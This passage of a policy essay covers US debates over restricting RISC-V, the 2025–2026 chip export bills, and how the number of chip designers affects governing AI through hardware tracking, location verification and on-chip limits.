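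A restriction would badly affect SiFive, whose vice-president Jack Kang told Reuters that it would be "like banning us from working on the internet". This exaggerates, since a company can apply for a licence, and SiFive has a commercial interest. Still, while large companies can pay lawyers to decide which meetings their engineers may attend, a small one like SiFive may find it cheaper to avoid any project with Chinese members.

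Andrew Huang, an American who designs and sells electronics, wrote to President Biden to oppose any restriction and published the letter as *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V* on the blog Bunnie Studios. He compared RISC-V to a dictionary. Anyone can use a dictionary's words to write a secret document, and a company can likewise use the open standard to design a private chip. He added that it is impractical to keep a published book away from America's enemies. Huang's electronics use VexRiscv, an open-source core from Europe, which illustrates how international RISC-V has become.

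Comparing RISC-V to a dictionary is accurate for the specification, but it doesn't answer the lawmakers' concern about unpublished expertise, because people who develop a specification together also learn from each other. Andrew Huang's fear that a broad rule could discourage American universities from teaching with RISC-V is more convincing, because classes often include foreign students and the 5G episode showed how companies behave when they can't tell what is legal.

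Andrew Huang's other main argument is that restricting work on RISC-V would benefit Arm. American companies that sell in China might give up RISC-V and pay royalties to Arm, a British firm that already dominates the market for small processors. Some lawmakers might accept this, because the American and British governments can stop Arm from selling a core, as happened with Alibaba. But that power is useful only while Chinese companies want Arm's designs, and a restriction would give them another reason to stop relying on those designs.

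Both CSET and Andrew Huang would rather have the government support American RISC-V companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set a precedent by helping to fund RISC-V's early development. The lawmakers also wanted the United States to build a strong open-source community with its allies, but one that China couldn't benefit from. Those aims conflict, because a group could keep its work secret from China only by not publishing it, and then other American and allied companies couldn't freely use it either.

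On this evidence, a general licence requirement would probably have harmed American companies, but it is less clear that it would have harmed Chinese ones. A narrow rule against helping Chinese military institutions with RISC-V would be easier to defend, but existing controls already restrict much of that help.

### The chip bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress has since concentrated on finished chips and the machines that make them. None of the main chip bills of 2025 and 2026 seems to name RISC-V or restrict work on instruction sets. The GAIN AI Act, which got most of the attention in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen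 Huang hearing* (2026).

Three bills have advanced further in 2026. The table draws partly on *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the versions that congressional negotiators agreed on.

| Bill | What it would do | What it would mean for a RISC-V chip |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | It would cover a fast accelerator with RISC-V control cores; the Senate text excludes CPUs |
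| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | An exported accelerator might need tracking, whatever its instruction set |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls | A Chinese designer could find it harder to get the chip made |

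The MATCH Act is probably the most important of the three for Chinese chip designers, because manufacturing limits them far more than instruction sets do. It would affect Dutch and Japanese toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission.

Jim Banks, who signed the 2023 letter on RISC-V as a member of the House, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* in the Senate in April 2026. The bill uses the same measures as BIS's existing rules, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and adds a test for memory and link bandwidth. A data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s would need a licence even if its arithmetic was slow. Nvidia's H20 falls just outside the performance limits but has about 4,000 GB/s of memory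 bandwidth, so the bill would write a licence requirement for it into law.

The bill also defines a stricter class of "restricted" chips, with a TPP of 21,000 or more. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, falls below this limit, and its B200, at 36,000, is above it. For chips that first went on the market after 1 January 2026, the limit is 4,800, or lower if the chip has a high performance density. Tenstorrent's Blackhole, with a TPP of about 5,750, went on sale in 2025 and so stays out of the stricter class, but an identical chip that a start-up launched in 2027 would be restricted. The bill would thus make it harder for newcomers than for established companies to sell to China, as BIS's January 2026 rule already does.

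The exclusion for CPUs is the clearest sign that Congress has moved away from the 2023 worries about RISC-V. The Senate text wouldn't cover a CPU unless it was a GPU "or similar", so it would exempt an ordinary RISC-V server processor, as well as Intel's Xeon 6. The wording could cause disputes over chips that combine features of CPUs and GPUs, such as a processor with a thousand RISC-V cores that do AI arithmetic themselves.

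The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a set of export-control bills in April 2026 despite concerns from the chip-tool industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). By July, senators planned to add all three bills to their version of the defence bill. They had shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), which the Office of Senator Jim Banks posted.

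Support grew in the autumn amid concern about chip smuggling and a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle the chips to China, which the company denies. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes demands from Republicans and Democrats for an inquiry and for tougher export controls in the defence bill.

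On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had not previously signalled support for the bills. Jensen Huang testified to Scott's committee the same day and acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

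By 9 December all three bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill, which The Business Times expected Congress to pass within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures were much more likely to pass as part of it than on their own.

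## What more chip designers would mean for governing AI through hardware

The location tracking in the Chip Security Act would be easier to introduce if three companies designed all the world's AI chips than if thirty did. The government would have only three firms to license and inspect, and three engineering teams to ask for new safeguards. Open standards would make this kind of regulation harder if they brought many new designers into the market, at least for the tasks that only a designer can do.

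### The argument from concentration

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for governing AI through hardware. Algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but computing power comes from physical machines. A large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and a regulator can count chips and work out their combined speed. All of this is easier because so few companies make the hardware. When the paper came out, TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, ASML was the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022, so rules for them could leave phones and laptops alone.

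The paper's proposals range from an international register of AI chips to chips that stop working when a licence expires. Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through the chip highly speculative. They also warned that central control over computing power could help oppressive governments and entrench powerful companies.

Designers are only one of the concentrated groups in this argument, and later work relies on them less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its plan for tracking chips on ASML, TSMC and the three HBM makers. Under an international agreement, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre, and could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. This plan would work much the same with thirty designers if they all used TSMC. However, the paper considers only technical feasibility, while the problems caused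 by having more designers would probably be mostly legal and commercial.

### Reporting sales

A register would record who made each accelerator, who bought it and who owns it now. With thirty designers, a regulator would have to check thirty sets of records, some from firms with no export lawyer. It couldn't safely ignore the small firms. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia sells in 2026 will have as much computing power as 23 million of its older H100s. A designer with a thousandth of that output would sell the equivalent of 23,000 H100s, enough for two data centres of 10 megawatts each, which is about the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

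Suppliers could provide much of the same information. Suppose a designer reports selling 100,000 accelerators with eight HBM stacks each, or 800,000 stacks in total. If the memory makers report delivering a million, the designer has to account for the other 200,000, which is enough for another 25,000 accelerators. Some may be in storage or in packages that failed, so the regulator would also need the packaging company's figures. But the regulator would ask the same three memory makers no matter how many designers there were.

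This check misses accelerators without HBM, such as Tenstorrent's Blackhole. Epoch AI expects half of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026, about 750,000, to use slower memory. Foundries would have to provide the count for chips like these. US rules already require them to report on some of their customers. But a foundry knows who ordered the wafers, not who bought the finished accelerators, so sellers and data centres would still have to report later transfers.

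Researchers without legal powers can still learn a lot about who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, a group that would probably grow if more designers sold to more small customers.

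### Checking where a chip is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method for checking where a chip is. A server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which sends back a reply that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds, counting travel both ways, is at most 500 km away, or 750 km if the signal travelled at full light speed. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip wasn't in China. A slow network could cause a false alarm, but it couldn't make a distant chip seem close.

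The chip needs firmware that answers the signal and a secret key that proves its identity. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would need only a firmware update because its chips already have the necessary hardware. Transformer cites research that puts the cost at perhaps less than $1 million. Even if thirty designers each paid that much, the total would be less than the price of one set of leading-edge masks.

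Thirty designers would be more of a problem for security. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, a smuggler who extracts a chip's key can use another device to answer in its place. Smugglers would prefer whichever brand protected its keys worst, so a regulator would have to test every design. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that no single approach works best for every chip, so the regulator might also have to accept several methods of verifying location. In one alternative, the machines in a cluster regularly check that their neighbours are still there.

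Other organisations could do part of the job:

- A specialist company could make a small security device that sits next to the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one or two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.
- Inspectors could identify chips by physical differences between them instead of by keys. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.
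- Auditors could visit data centres and count the chips, which the Chip Security Act would allow as an alternative to electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill only asks for "periodic" audits, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand.

Cloud companies could also report where their chips are. Nvidia said it would require this of certain overseas providers, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). If thirty designers each set their own terms, a provider could face thirty different reporting requirements, which a government could replace with a single rule.

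Having one dominant designer hasn't prevented smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using over 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up there. At about a kilowatt per H100, that would be 1.5 million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips, which use more power. The two estimates may cover different periods, but the gap suggests that nobody has a reliable count. The *No Red Flags* estimate relies partly on trade statistics, in which the value of servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Some of the difference comes from ordinary servers that reached China legally through other countries.

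A dominant designer can quickly cut off customers once it decides to. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If there were thirty designers, a customer refused by one could try another.

### Limiting what a chip can do

Limits on use depend most on the designer, who has to build them into the chip or its firmware. Sastry and colleagues describe a small processor on the chip that holds a digital licence. A regulator renews the licence periodically, and if it expires, the chip slows down or stops. In another proposal, a chip can exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, so its owner can't build a large training cluster.

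A chip could also count its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic and memory use, but it also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip metering. The hard part is making the counters reliable when the chip's owner wants to cheat. With thirty designers, a regulator would also have to add up readings from different brands, which might not count operations the same way. A customer who wanted to avoid the limits would need to find only one designer who left the counters out.

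*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the countries where AI chips are made could together require security features in every chip. Foundries would then refuse any design without those features. But foundries can't easily tell what a customer's design does, so an independent laboratory would probably have to certify each one. Memory makers could refuse to supply designers of uncertified chips, but they have no control over a chip after its sale.

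Data centres are the best substitute for chip designers as a point of control. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and can stop a job no matter who designed the chips. The US government already uses data centres in this way. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes how the November rule increases scrutiny of sales to data centres that third parties run abroad.

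This doesn't help if the data centre's owner is the one breaking the rules. For that case, Koopmanschap and Barten propose sending inspectors, installing cameras, and measuring power use and network traffic from outside the chips. Such measurements might also work on chips without security features, though Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether the measurements would cover every case. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to the whole building.

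### Which input matters most

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares two American policies. Under strict enforcement, the United States stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese companies from using its chips remotely and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese companies can rent American computing power, but only from the big American cloud companies. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have installed in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, including what they rent. The percentages show the Chinese total as a percentage of the American one.

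| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |
| Transactional | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |

Fast growth in production would more than triple China's relative computing power under strict enforcement. A switch to the transactional policy would have the same effect if production grew slowly. China's ability to manufacture chips therefore matters about as much as American policy in these scenarios. The two fivefold gaps are not equally secure for China, though, because the United States could cut off the computing power that China rents. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between strict enforcement and the transactional approach.

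Rhodium doesn't include the number of chip designers as a variable, and adding it probably wouldn't change the results much, because new Chinese designers would compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production until about 2028. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia 99 times Huawei's total computing power, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much as Nvidia using only Chinese memory. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, it would reach 11%.

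By then, each chip's performance would be the larger constraint, and a better design could improve it. But Chinese designers would still have to work with half the transistor density that TSMC offers.

Epoch AI compares what Huawei and Nvidia produce in a year, whereas Rhodium Group compares the total computing power available in each country. Epoch AI also predicts a gap of about 17.5 times between individual Nvidia and Huawei chips in 2027, which is easy to confuse with Rhodium's figure of 17.

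### What open hardware could add

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, each would need to trust the security features in the other's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted designers and manufacturers among the unsolved problems. China would have little reason to believe Nvidia's claim that a counter in its GPU was accurate. If the counter used an open-source core, engineers from both countries could read the design and look for back doors.

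Using RISC-V doesn't guarantee that outsiders can inspect a chip's design, since many RISC-V cores are secret. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design that Google and its partners announced in 2019, is a useful precedent and contains a RISC-V core. It can check that a computer starts with the right software, but it doesn't monitor AI work. Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors would have to take sample chips apart and compare them with the published files, which would be far easier for a small security chip than for a whole accelerator. Nobody seems to have shown that this works for AI chips.

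Shared standards could also make thirty designers easier to regulate. If they all used the same security block, a regulator could test it once and then check that each designer had connected it properly. UCIe 4.0 already lets one die check that another is in the state it reports, so the block could perhaps be a separate chiplet. But a flaw in the block would affect every designer's chips.

A market with several strong chip designers might also be politically easier to regulate, because lawmakers could ask more than one company whether a requirement was practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's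 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

### Do controls speed up the search for substitutes?

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips could push it to build a separate supply chain, which would leave other governments with less influence over China's AI. An article in the journal American Affairs argues that this is happening. It attributes China's current drive for self-reliance in chips mainly to competition over AI and the need to replace Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and rejects the common view that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively.

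David Feith argues on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that the controls are working because China's best chips are falling further behind America's. Both could be right, since China can make more of its own chips while Nvidia improves faster. Neither argument shows how quickly China would have developed its own chips without the controls.

The answer affects how to read Rhodium's scenarios, which vary American policy and the growth of Chinese production independently. If strict enforcement itself caused production to grow fast, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to widen the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold, so the United States would still have a larger lead in the meantime.
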